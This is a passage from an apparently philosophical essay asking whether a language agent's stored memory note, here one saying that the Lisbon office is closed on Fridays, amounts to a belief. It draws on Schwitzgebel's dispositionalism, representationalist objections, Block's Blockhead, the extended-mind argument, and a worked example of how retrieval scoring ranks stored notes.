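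Schwitzgebel counts Gilbert Ryle as a forerunner. In 1949, Ryle wrote about the belief that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin. For Ryle, someone who believes this tells others so and objects if they deny it, but also skates warily, shudders and imagines disasters.

No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief. A believer has to match the stereotype "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects", and what is appropriate depends on why somebody is asking. Schwitzgebel imagines a child who reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 and remembers it, but has no idea whether the Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. We can say that she believes it if we are wondering how she will do in a quiz on dates, but we probably shouldn't if we want to know what she understands about the settlement of America, even though her state of mind is the same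 in both cases.

The dispositions also hold only if all else is equal. If Joe doesn't mention his beer to a thirsty guest because he is stingy with it, nobody would infer that he has forgotten it. His stinginess excuses his silence, as would a gunman forbidding him to speak or a momentary blackout. But if someone asks Joe whether he has any beer, and he understands the question, has no reason to lie and still says no, he has no such excuse, and it is natural to conclude that he doesn't realise the beer is there.

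Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could list all the excuses. He thinks that when we judge an excuse, we consider how far the failure is likely to spread to other situations and how much those situations matter. He compares this to the rule that Los Angeles freeways slow down at five o'clock on weekdays, which is still useful even though holidays are an exception.

Where there is an excuse, the agent may still have the disposition, but something else may be masking it. A glass wrapped in thick foam is still fragile, though it would survive a fall. Suppose the scheduling agent has instructions to accept any date a user picks without comment, and it books a Friday in Lisbon at a user's request. To find out whether the instruction masked a disposition to object, a developer can delete the instruction and repeat the request. If the agent now objects, it already had the disposition. If it books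 the Friday again, the instruction wasn't the reason it didn't object the first time.

Such experiments are easier to run on agents than on people, because a developer can restart an agent from the same state with one line changed. Some excuses are still hard to judge. Schwitzgebel counts distraction by other mental demands as only a partial excuse, which tends to leave it vague what the person believes. The agent's equivalent is a context so full of other material that the note has no effect. This is a fair excuse if it happens once during an unusually busy hour, but an agent whose context is that full most of the day seldom behaves as if it believes the note.

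### The stereotype for the Lisbon note

If the scheduling agent believes that the Lisbon office is closed on Fridays, then, all else being equal, it should do at least the following:

1. When someone asks whether the office is open on Fridays, it answers that it is closed.
2. When Friday is the only day that suits everybody else, it does not book a Friday meeting there.
3. When someone asks whether a courier can deliver a parcel on the 11th, which happens to be a Friday, it works out that nobody will be there to take it.
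4. When a user mentions a plan to drop in on Friday afternoon, it corrects the user, though nobody asked.
5. When the Lisbon manager writes on a Friday that the whole team is at their desks, it asks whether the closure still applies.
6. It does these things however people word their messages, including when they write in Portuguese or call Friday "the day before the weekend".
7. It also takes the closure into account in tasks that have nothing to do with meetings, such as ordering lunches for the office or drafting a contract with the cleaners.

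A calendar filter that blocks every Lisbon Friday would pass the second test every time, but hardly anyone would say it has a belief. It would fail the others because it can't answer questions, draw conclusions or order lunches. The sixth test rules out systems that react only to particular words. The fifth is included because believers respond to evidence. If the manager confirms that the office has gone back to opening on Fridays, the agent should start booking Friday meetings there, and it should then fail the first four tests.

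Because a model's output can vary between runs, each test needs repeating. An agent that declines the Friday in nineteen runs out of twenty is disposed to decline it, while one that declines in eleven has that disposition only weakly or not at all. Schwitzgebel allows that having a disposition may be a matter of degree. The list as a whole has no pass mark either. A travel manager will care most about the second and third tests, and a receptionist about the first. An agent that reliably passes some tests and fails others is between believing and not believing.

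### Why the note is not the belief

None of these tests refers to the note, and a tester could run them all without opening the agent's files. Schwitzgebel calls this kind of theory superficialism, which he defines in a later paper, *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, as the view that whether something believes P depends entirely on facts at its surface. In his own version, the surface consists of actual and possible behaviour, conscious experience, and the cognitive states that connect them. It excludes the brain's wiring and a program's low-level design.

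In people, behavioural dispositions are much easier to observe than the mechanisms that produce them. In a language agent the reverse is partly true, because reading the note takes a moment, while establishing the agent's dispositions may take hundreds of runs. The note is still part of the mechanism, since it helps produce the behaviour.

On this view, the note is at most part of the cause of the belief. Other parts include the search that finds the note, the program that places it in the context and the model that responds to it. Suppose a developer deletes the note and retrains the model until it passes every test exactly as before. A dispositionalist will say that the agent still believes what it believed before. If the developer instead copies the note to a second agent whose program never reads its store, the dispositionalist will say that the second agent does not gain the belief.

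Schwitzgebel gives a similar pair of examples about plaid dungarees. In the first, an alien, rather like Rudolfo, has unfamiliar insides but familiar reactions. It recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees and thinks less of anyone who wears them. In the second, a creature has insides just like ours but none of these reactions, and no excuse for lacking them. He suggests that most of us would say the alien finds plaid dungarees hideous and the other creature doesn't.

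Even when they apply dispositionalism, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini still treat having the sentence stored in memory as the best candidate for the belief, because that state comes with the right dispositions. A strict dispositionalist would reply that those dispositions are the belief.

Schwitzgebel makes a concession that might bring the two positions together. In a footnote that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum quote, he is willing to identify believing with an underlying state, provided that the state comes with the right dispositions in every world the laws of nature permit. A sentence in the agent's memory doesn't come close to meeting this condition, because the same sentence has different effects when the model or the search is different. The complete state of the weights, the program and the memory store might meet it, but that state includes much more than the sentence.

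### Do dispositions explain behaviour?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that dispositions don't cause anything by themselves. A fragile glass won't break until something hits it. Similarly, a disposition to avoid Fridays won't lead an agent to offer Thursday until some mental event triggers it, and they think this event is the activation of a representation.

A dispositionalist could answer that whatever underlies the disposition does the causing. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that this can't be a particular kind of brain state, because nobody has found one that corresponds to a given belief. If it is a psychological state, the obvious candidate is a mental representation, and then the dispositionalist has adopted the rival theory. Denying that beliefs cause anything doesn't help either, because Schwitzgebel accepts that people use beliefs as premises in reasoning, and when someone reasons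 from a premise, one belief causes another.

They also use the card-sorting experiment to argue against dispositionalism. People are disposed to pile up the same cards whether they believe they should pile up spades and clubs or cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, so that disposition can't explain why the negative instruction slowed them down. A representationalist can explain the delay, because someone with the negative instruction who sees a spade must first work out that it is neither a diamond nor a heart. A dispositionalist can say that believing the negative instruction *is* a disposition to sort the cards slowly and badly, but this only restates the result. An agent might show the same effect if its note read "The Lisbon office is not open on any day that is not Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday". If it made more mistakes than before, the wording would explain why.

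Another of their arguments is that beliefs, like sentences, are true or false, but it is hard to see how a disposition could be false. Stalnaker's definition suggests an answer, which is roughly that the agent's belief is true if the world is as it would have to be for the agent's choices to serve its desires. If the office has started opening on Fridays again without announcing it, an agent that still turns down Friday meetings is getting something wrong, whether or not any sentence is involved.

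Schwitzgebel answers the complaint about causes by comparing beliefs to personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain makes them seek company, but the extraversion is the pattern of seeking it. He adds that "because" needn't refer to a part of the mechanism, as when we say that a glass broke because it was fragile.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that knowing a person is conscientious can help us understand why the person has no credit card debt and predict that the sink won't be full of dirty dishes. But conscientiousness isn't a component of the mechanism that gets the dishes washed. They think beliefs are components of the mechanisms that produce behavior, and that identifying them is a job for cognitive science.

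Schwitzgebel thinks this suits a science of human beings but not a concept that should also cover aliens and machines. Suppose two friends, Trina and Jordan, react to plaid dungarees in exactly the same ways but differ in their inner architecture. We could reserve "believes" for Trina and say that Jordan "schmelieves" the dungarees are hideous. We would then need a third word for what they have in common, and we would use that word most, especially for people we had just met.

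Language agents make this example realistic. One scheduling agent may rely on a note, another on a knowledge graph and another on retrained weights. A company deciding whether to let them book travel to Lisbon wants to know the same thing about each: what it is disposed to do. But an engineer trying to find out why one of them booked a Friday needs the note, the search log and the context. Being told that the agent wasn't disposed to avoid Fridays won't help. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right about the engineer's question, though a dispositionalist can agree that the note explains the booking and still deny that the note is the belief.

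The card-sorting result is also less general than it may look. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, side with the representationalists, but they think many beliefs, such as those about a friend's face or the smell of rosemary, don't have the form of sentences. If they are right, sentence structure can explain how people handle instructions about cards without being what makes something a belief.

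### An agent that looks everything up

In 1981, Ned Block described an imaginary machine that philosophers now call Blockhead. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone speaks to the machine, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and produces the next line. Nobody could build it. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be $10^{100}$ hundred-word conversations, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. But the machine is logically possible, and it would converse as well as its programmers. Most people feel that it wouldn't understand anything it said, and if they are right, perfect verbal behaviour isn't enough for belief.

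Adam Bradley uses Blockhead to argue against the claim that language agents have beliefs. In *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing* (2025), he argues that both the behaviour and the architecture of language agents give reason to doubt that they have the mental states Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute to them. Suppose we keep the scheduling agent's program, store and search but replace its model with an enormous table that lists, for every possible context, the output the model would have given. The table gives Thursday for the context that contains the Lisbon note and Friday for the same context without it. This agent passes all seven tests and does as well as before on Fodor's three conditions, since its note is still true or false, still affects the bookings, and still lets people predict them in the ordinary way. So the example is as awkward for someone who relies on those conditions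 as for a dispositionalist.

A narrow dispositionalist can accept that the agent with the table believes the office is closed. Schwitzgebel describes a stranger case, a figure of solid balsa wood that would always act like someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous. Such a figure is presumably physically impossible, but behaviourists and interpretationists have to say that it would find the dungarees hideous. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject those theories.

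According to wide dispositionalism, if the table feels no surprise, it lacks part of the stereotype for belief and is at best a borderline believer. This verdict is easier to accept, but the reason for it seems wrong. Blockhead bothers people mainly because it never works anything out, and it would probably still bother them if it had feelings while it looked up its lines.

A language model with billions of weights has nowhere near enough room for a literal lookup table, so it has to generalise. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that such models are still something like Blockhead, mimics that memorise and repeat patterns from their training text. It concludes that their abilities challenge many traditional criticisms of neural networks, but that we need to study how models learn and what happens inside them to get beyond the comparison with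 Blockhead.

A superficialist can make only limited use of this. If the real agent believes and the table doesn't *because* the model works things out, then belief depends on inner workings, and superficialism is false. But a superficialist can still treat inner workings as evidence about dispositions. If researchers find that the model calculates weekdays from dates, we can expect it to pass the third test on dates that nobody has tried, whereas a table made from past conversations would fail on them. This addresses the worry that a real agent might be a crude imitation, but it doesn't solve the problem of Block's complete table.

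Goldstein and Levinstein observe that nearly every theory explains belief by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. A theory that required both could exclude the table, which has the dispositions but arguably represents nothing, and the note that no program reads. It seems to fit the examples better than either requirement alone. But it would no longer be dispositionalism in Schwitzgebel's sense, because two systems with the same dispositions could differ in what they believe.

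### Does a believer have to feel anything?

A person who believed that the Lisbon office was closed would probably feel surprised if someone there answered the phone on a Friday. An agent can write that it is surprised, but that doesn't show that it feels anything. Schwitzgebel reports that most scientists and most of the public think AI systems are not yet conscious in any meaningful way, and he expects this agreement to break down. If agents have no experiences, then on his theory they are at best in-between believers, however well they do on the seven tests.

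Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that few theories of belief require conscious experience, and that these theories are probably right not to. They argue that if advanced aliens made contact with us, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs while still wondering whether their kind of mind could be conscious. They also say that, as far as they know, Schwitzgebel gives no argument that including experience explains more than cognitive dispositions alone do.

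In 2002, Schwitzgebel appealed to experience to answer some old objections to behaviourism. One objection concerns Galen Strawson's "weather watchers", imaginary creatures that have beliefs about the weather but cannot act on them. According to Schwitzgebel, they count as believers because they still have the right experiences and cognitive dispositions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think a narrow dispositionalist can answer such objections too. A weather watcher that sees dark clouds and infers that the ground will be wet has a cognitive disposition that goes with believing in rain, whether or not the inference feels like anything.

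In the later paper, Schwitzgebel argues that we care what people believe because we care about their inner lives as well as their actions. Someone whose new boyfriend wears plaid dungarees wants to know what her friend privately thinks of the dungarees, not only what the friend will say. He also imagines a person who behaves in every way as if plaid dungarees were hideous but feels inner delight at the sight of them. We would hesitate to say that this person finds them hideous.

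That example shows that having the *wrong* experiences counts against a belief, but not that having no experiences does. Schwitzgebel accepts that intuitions probably diverge about beings without experiences. If the scheduling agent has no inner life, it has no private conviction that the office is open. When people ask whether a colleague knows the Lisbon opening hours, they usually care about whether the meetings will happen, not about the colleague's inner life. Inner life would matter more for a belief such as "my friend has forgiven me".

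The example of the aliens is less convincing, because someone who feels sure that the aliens have beliefs may be assuming, without noticing, that they are conscious. Still, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini seem to have the better case for ordinary factual beliefs, such as the one about Lisbon.

Schwitzgebel doesn't want doubts about consciousness to hold up useful talk about machines, so he introduces a second notion, belief*, with an asterisk. A system has it if it has the right behavioural dispositions, along with cognitive dispositions that we can describe in terms of behaviour. A language model, he suggests, believes* that P if it meets these conditions:

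- It consistently outputs P, or something to the same effect, when someone asks about P directly.
- It frequently does so when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely outputs a denial of P, a profession of ignorance about P, or a denial of something that plainly follows from P and its other beliefs*.
- When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes a later output of Q easier.
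- These dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence against P turns up.

He deliberately leaves the conditions imprecise, and says that an ascription of belief* need only be good enough for the purpose at hand. The conditions don't require experience or any particular inner workings, so Block's table could have beliefs* too.

When Schwitzgebel tried some models in early 2025, they often answered inconsistently. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then listed manganese, iron and cobalt in the right order, and finally answered cobalt. He didn't think it had a belief* on the matter. The models were already very stable on common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and he expected them to improve quickly on the rest.

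General knowledge would not give a model a belief* about one company's office in Lisbon, so here the agent depends on its store. Once the note is in the context, a capable model may well meet the first four conditions. Stability is harder to achieve, because if the search finds the note for some requests and misses it for others, the agent's answers will change without new evidence. The same may happen if the program drops the note while condensing the store.

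Schwitzgebel thinks it will be practically unavoidable to talk about robots as having beliefs when they share a building with people. He imagines a nursing assistant robot that left a patient's pills in a drawer yesterday. Someone moves them while the robot is away. When the pills are due, the robot goes to the drawer, finds them gone and asks whether anybody has moved them. The natural explanation is that it thought the pills were still there. If the Lisbon office starts opening on Fridays again and nobody tells the scheduling agent, people will explain its refusals in the same way.

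Schwitzgebel expects the meaning of "believe" to broaden until the word literally applies to such machines, with few people bothering to add an asterisk. He expects the question of whether the machines *really* believe to sound like a philosopher's quibble. People who still want to mark the difference that consciousness makes will then need another word.

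## Whose belief would it be: the model's, or that of the model and its store together?

When people say that the scheduling agent thinks the Lisbon office is closed, they assume that "the agent" refers to a single thing. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) questions this assumption. A sentence about what "the AI" thinks or fears presupposes something unified enough to think or fear, but "the AI" may refer to a trained model or to a larger arrangement of models, memory, tools and schedulers. Both theories of belief have to settle which is meant, since a representationalist must specify whose representation the note is and a dispositionalist whose dispositions the seven tests measure.

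The belief might belong to the model alone, to the model with its current context, or to the whole system with its store. The computer that runs the model is a poor candidate because, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?*, a single conversation may pass between servers in different states, while each server handles many conversations at once.

### Three candidates

Goldstein and Levinstein look for beliefs in the language model itself. That is reasonable for general knowledge, but saving the note about Fridays doesn't change the model's weights. The model would decline a Friday meeting if its context contained the note and book one just as readily if its context contained the opposite, so it has no belief of its own about the office. If the model alone is the subject, then, the note isn't a belief even in Case A, where the agent retrieves it and offers Thursday.

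Another possibility is that the belief belongs to the model together with its current context, and Beckmann and Butlin defend a view of this kind. They call the model as it takes part in a single conversation a *virtual instance*, and argue that it is more unified than a transcript. As the model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes sets of numbers that later steps can use, so those steps receive earlier material already interpreted. In Llama 3 70B, which is far smaller than the leading models, the step at token 101 draws on 64,000 connections to earlier steps. Some of what these connections carry resembles beliefs and intentions. Beckmann and Butlin are answering the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks that successive steps share only the transcript and the weights, and that the lasting partner in a conversation is an illusion.

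If Beckmann and Butlin are right, a virtual instance can believe that the office is closed once the note enters its context, but the belief ends with the session. During the ten days between the colleague's message and the request for a budget review, the agent does not believe that the Lisbon office is closed on Fridays. Each later session has to learn about the closure by reading the note, which is then more like a message from one session to the next than a belief.

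The belief can last through those ten days only if its subject includes the store. This fits how people talk, since someone who says on a Sunday that the scheduling agent knows about Fridays isn't referring to any particular session. Another reason to consider the whole system is that it may have abilities the bare model lacks, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026). In the card game Hanabi, for example, explicit reasoning and checking steps turned failed coordination into reasonable play. But the textbook also reports that research into internal representations has dealt almost entirely with bare models, so a representationalist who picks the whole system has to rely mostly on evidence from its behaviour.

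In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes that we are talking to a virtual entity that is bound to the memory thread of a conversation and has what he calls quasi-beliefs. A store that carries notes between conversations fits this proposal less neatly, because the memory no longer belongs to just one thread.

### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known argument for counting a written record as part of a mind. Clark and Chalmers describe two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook in which he writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and walks there too.

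Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed this before he opened his notebook, because the entry plays the role for him that memory plays for her. They reject the alternative view that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, because it adds a needless step to the explanation of nearly everything he does. Explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory would add the same needless step.

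Clark and Chalmers also imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake and so walks to 51st Street. Since the two men differ only in their notebooks, Clark and Chalmers conclude that what a person believes can depend on something outside the head.

Gertler, who criticises the argument, reconstructs it with the premise that Otto's records play the same part in explaining his behaviour as ordinary beliefs do. Whether an agent's notes do so can be checked against the four features that, according to Clark and Chalmers, make Otto's case a clear one:

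1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. The information is directly available without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

### Does an agent use its store as Otto uses his notebook?

An agent with an available store may not consult it. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, apply Clark and Chalmers's conditions to language agents and report a clear failure. In a task with five facts to recall, their agents saved up to seventeen items but read from the store only once per run, retrieving at most eight items. With the basic version of the store, every fact an agent missed was in the store but not among the items retrieved. An agent that uses its store this little hardly relies on it as Otto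 relies on his notebook.

An agent may also neglect its store because the model already has an answer. In *The Library Theorem*, Mainen (2026) found that when models used an index to look up encyclopedia material, their own understanding of the content interfered with the lookup. Mainen argues that a model and its store form one extended cognitive system only if the model actually consults the store. A scheduling agent that assumes offices are open on weekdays, and so never searches for a note about Lisbon, would fail this test.

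A developer can fix much of this in the program. Khan and Lipizzi built a guard that searches the store before every action to check whether the agent has already done the same thing. The scheduling agent's program could similarly search for notes about a city before every booking there. The agent would then meet the first condition for bookings, though perhaps not for ordering lunches.

Khan and Lipizzi interpret direct availability largely as a matter of speed. If memory may take up at most a share $\beta$ of the agent's time, a reasoning step takes $r$ seconds and a lookup takes $c$ seconds, the number of lookups it can afford per step is

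$$f_{\max} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{r}{c}.$$

If an agent takes one-second steps and spends a tenth of each on memory, it has time for about 0.36 lookups per step when it reaches its store and search service over a network, and about 950 when both are on the same machine. When Khan and Lipizzi fixed the time available for memory and slowed only the store, needless repeated actions rose from none in twelve to an average of 7.2 in twelve, because the guard against repetition no longer had time to look anything up.

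Lookup speed matters less for belief than for engineering. Clark and Chalmers imagine Lucy, whose memory has only a slow link to the rest of her mind, and they say she still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. They would hesitate only if she had to struggle to recall it, with mixed results. So an agent has a stronger claim to believe what its Lisbon note says if a slow lookup always finds the note than if a fast one misses it whenever a user writes "the Portuguese capital". Khan and Lipizzi apply their speed requirement only to working memory, and they treat Otto's notebook as long-term memory, which can be slow.

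Whether the agent endorses the note automatically is harder to judge. If it phones the Lisbon office to check the note before each booking, it is treating the note as a tip. But if it checks only when it gets evidence against the note, such as a Friday message from the manager saying that everyone is at their desks, it is behaving like a person who has a belief and finds reason to doubt it. Otto, too, can double-check an odd entry and still rely on his notebook.

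Too much trust is also a problem. A model that accepted every sentence in its context would endorse a stranger's email as readily as its own notes, so its endorsement would not distinguish the notes from other text. For the comparison with Otto to work, the agent should act on a stored note in circumstances where it would question the same words from an unknown sender.

### Notes that someone else wrote

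Otto writes his own notebook, but a user, a background process, another agent or an intruder can add to an agent's notes without the agent's agreement. The fourth condition would exclude these additions, at least until the agent accepts them. It might also exclude the agent's own notes, if "consciously" means that the writer must have experiences.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure about this condition, because people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They also suggest that the account could drop history and consider only how the subject is now disposed to use the information. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) gives a reason not to require deliberate storage, at least for memory. In its experiments, artificial agents that learned from rewards used features of their surroundings as external memory without setting out to store anything.

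Without the fourth condition, however, an agent can acquire a belief very easily. Suppose an administrator types "The Lisbon office is closed on Fridays" into the file at midnight, and the agent's program reliably loads the whole file before any booking. A minute later, the agent meets the other three conditions, though the model has never processed the sentence. Clark and Chalmers raise a similar puzzle when they ask whether they believe what is on the page in front of them before they read it.

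A dispositionalist can accept the midnight belief, because from then on the agent would decline a Friday booking. A representationalist who requires only that beliefs have the right sort of effects can accept it too. One who also requires the right sort of causes, such as evidence, may not count it as a belief until the agent has had a chance to reject the sentence. This seems too strict, since people hold many beliefs that they never had a chance to examine. The administrator's note gives the agent no justification to offer if someone asks why it thinks the office is closed, but people's beliefs often have this fault too.

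### Connected to a mind, or part of one?

Adams and Aizawa's main objection, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, is that a close connection to something that thinks doesn't make an object part of the thinking. They illustrate this with a joke that asks why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answers, "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Extended Mind* (2014) uses the example of the kidneys, which filter blood that the heart pumps to them. The filtering happens in the kidneys, not throughout the circulatory system.

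The claim is that Otto believes something and that his notebook is part of what makes this so. Nobody claims that the notebook itself believes anything, just as nobody claims that a single neuron does. But Adams and Aizawa (2001) are right that Otto's connection to the notebook can't establish the claim by itself. In *The bounds of cognition*, they accept that a mind could extend beyond the body and deny only that anyone has shown a real case. They think cognition requires representations with original meaning, which seems to rule out a notebook and an English sentence in a file. Menary (2010) replies that they have no theory of how a representation gets such meaning.

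The objection is easiest to accept for Otto because he would be a complete person without his notebook. He would still have wishes, habits and some memories, and he could still believe that the address was written down somewhere. The scheduling agent has no comparable life without its store. Its weights are the same as those in thousands of other agents, and its program may be too. No lasting individual remains to use the store, so it is harder to treat the store as a tool.

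Yet the model's lack of memory also helps Adams and Aizawa. Otto's notebook supplements a mind that is already there, whereas between sessions the agent's store is a file that nothing is reading. When a session opens, the note reaches the model as text, just as an email would. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, stress that stored memories never update the model and are "just another form of context". Anyone who believes that only the model thinks will see the store as text read by a series of short-lived readers.

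How much this matters depends on whether the question is about thinking or about standing belief. Working out that the 11th is a Friday takes a running process, and the store doesn't run. A standing belief needs no such process. Inga keeps hers in dreamless sleep because she would act on it if someone woke her, and the idle scheduling agent would offer Thursday if someone sent it a request. So the objection is weaker against the agent's standing beliefs than against Otto's, provided we treat the whole system as one subject.

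Recent engineering papers don't settle whose belief it would be. Khan and Lipizzi say their claim holds only for readers who already define working memory by its function. Zhou and colleagues treat the boundary between agent and environment as a design choice that affects performance, and avoid any claim about where the mind ends.

Another defence does not rely on a comparison with biological memory. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), a paper on people who use chatbots, describes "second wave" theorists, for whom a tool can extend a mind by doing something the brain does not. A store fits this description well, since one fact in it can be changed without altering the rest, which is difficult to do in the model's weights. But this would make the store part of the agent's cognition without making each note a belief. Pen and paper also help with long multiplication, and few would say that the writer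 believes a half-finished sum on the page.

### The same store with a different model

Twin Otto has the same brain as Otto but a different notebook. With a language agent, we can instead keep the notebook and change the brain. Suppose a developer replaces the scheduling agent's model overnight but leaves its program and store unchanged.

Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation contains two minds in succession if one model replaces another partway through. When researchers asked a Claude model for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote one ending in "rabbit", and a representation of that word was active before the line began. If another model took over after the first two words of the line, it would receive the text but not the plan to end with "rabbit", and might end with "habit" instead. On the view Beckmann and Butlin attribute to Chalmers, a single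 individual continues through the change, because the new model takes over the old one's conversation.

The Lisbon note should survive a change of model better than a half-finished rhyme, because its words state the whole fact. But models given the same history differ measurably in their behavior, so on both theories the agent has to be examined again after the change. If the new model treats old notes as unreliable, the agent no longer believes that the office is closed, even though the file has not changed.

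Twin Otto's mistake shows that different text can produce a different belief with the same reader. Replacing the model can remove the belief even if the text stays the same. So the belief depends on both the text and its reader. The model and program determine whether the agent believes the note, and if it does, the sentence largely determines the content of that belief.

Some systems send easy requests to one model and hard requests to another. Suppose only the model for hard requests acts on the Lisbon note. If each model with its context is a separate subject, one kind of subject believes the note and the other doesn't. If the whole system is the subject, a dispositionalist will say it is in between believing the note and not believing it.

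### One store, several agents

Suppose the company adds a catering agent that reads the same store. The scheduling agent schedules no meetings in Lisbon on Fridays, but the catering agent still orders Friday lunches for the office.

A dispositionalist who counts two agents will say that only the scheduling agent believes the office is closed. A representationalist can agree, because the same sentence plays the role of a belief in one agent but not the other. If both agents used the sentence properly, the representationalist could say either that they share one belief, which is the stored sentence, or that each has its own belief, which is the state of having that sentence stored for use. In the second case, both beliefs would depend on the same file.

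Perrier and Bennett observe, though, that when agents share a model and have overlapping stores, it is unclear whether they are separate agents or different views of one system. If the two agents are one, the company has a single agent that avoids Friday meetings and orders Friday lunches, and its dispositions only partly match the stereotype. Separate goals, permissions and private notes would be reasons to count two.

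Clark and Chalmers allow for beliefs that depend on other people, as when one partner in a very close couple relies on the other's memory, provided there is a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. Agents that share a store can be more closely connected than any couple. If the scheduling agent changes the note to say that Lisbon is open on Fridays, the catering agent may change its behaviour at the next lookup without receiving a message. This is communication if we count the agents as two believers, and a change of mind if we count them as one.

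### Copies, deletions and backups

Copying the store is a simpler case. If a developer sets up a second scheduling agent with the same model, the same program and a copy of the store, both theories predict two believers with the same belief. The two agents can later disagree. If a colleague tells only one of them that Lisbon has started opening on Fridays again, that agent will start booking Friday meetings while the other still declines them.

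If someone deletes the store during a session, what happens to the belief depends on which candidate holds it. The model with its context may still believe that the office is closed, because a copy of the note remains in the context. The whole system keeps the belief only until that session ends, and any session opened in the meantime starts without it. The model alone never had the belief, so the deletion doesn't change what it believes.

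A view that ties the subject to its memory might imply that deleting everything ends one subject and starts another. This seems too dramatic for the scheduling agent, which still has the same job, instructions and users. Those users would naturally say it had forgotten about Lisbon.

Suppose an engineer restores the store from a backup a week later. The agent starts declining Friday meetings again, though it has received no new evidence about the office. It did not believe in the closure during that week, because it might have booked a Friday meeting if someone had asked for one. Inga, by contrast, kept her belief about the address while she was asleep, since she could have given the address if someone had woken her.

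## Is a note that is never retrieved a belief?

A standing belief can go unused for years, so a note can be a belief even if it has never entered the context.

In Case B, the scheduling agent has the note "The Lisbon office is closed on Fridays" in its store, but the program never retrieves it. The case is easy if the only reason is that nobody has given the agent work involving Lisbon. Given such work, the program would retrieve the note and the agent would avoid Friday, so representationalists and dispositionalists can both say the agent believes the office is closed on Fridays. The case is harder if work involving Lisbon comes in every week and the search returns other notes each time.

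### How a note misses the cut

The Smallville program chose among a character's memories with a scoring rule that, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, most retrieval-based memory systems still use. For each entry, the program of Park and colleagues computes

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}.$$

Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of hours of game time since the program last retrieved the entry, so it halves about every six days. The model rates each entry's importance from 1 to 10 when the program first saves it. Cleaning up a room got a 2, and asking one's crush out on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to the current query. The program turns both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It then rescales all three quantities so that the lowest value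 in the store becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and fills the context with the top-ranked entries.

Suppose the scheduling agent uses this rule and has room to retrieve only three notes. The program saved the Lisbon note ten days ago and has not retrieved it since, so its recency is $0.995^{240}$, or about 0.30. The model rated its importance 4, which rescales to 0.33. The table compares the Lisbon note with three others for two requests. The example uses invented importance and relevance figures and assumes that all other stored notes score lower.

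| Note | Recency | Importance | Relevance to "Plan next week" | Total | Relevance to "Is Lisbon open on Friday?" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board meets next Wednesday at nine. | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 2.52 | 0.10 | 1.82 |
| Marta is on leave next week. | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 2.35 | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| Weekly plans go out on Monday morning. | 0.79 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 2.23 | 0.10 | 1.33 |
| The Lisbon office is closed on Fridays. | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.63 |

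When a user asks for a plan, the Lisbon note ranks last by a wide margin, and the agent may well schedule something in Lisbon on the Friday. When a user asks about Lisbon directly, the note ranks second, behind an irrelevant note about a board meeting that is recent and important. Retrieving the Lisbon note resets its recency to 1, but if someone asks for the weekly plan a minute later, its total is still only 1.63, and it would need to beat 2.23.

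Retrieval can fail partly because the model rates a note's importance before anyone knows which tasks it will be relevant to. It can also fail because, as Du points out, what a user has just typed is often a poor search query. Someone who asks "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two sessions ago, not the stored sentence that most resembles the question.

The Smallville characters sometimes failed to retrieve a relevant memory, or retrieved only some of the memories they needed. Rajiv Patel had heard that Sam Moore was running for mayor, but told an interviewer who asked about the election that he hadn't been following it closely. Tom Moreno's program retrieved a plan to discuss the election with Isabella at her Valentine's Day party, but not the memory of hearing about the party, so he said he knew what he had to do at the party, if there was one.

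### How often memory systems miss what they have stored

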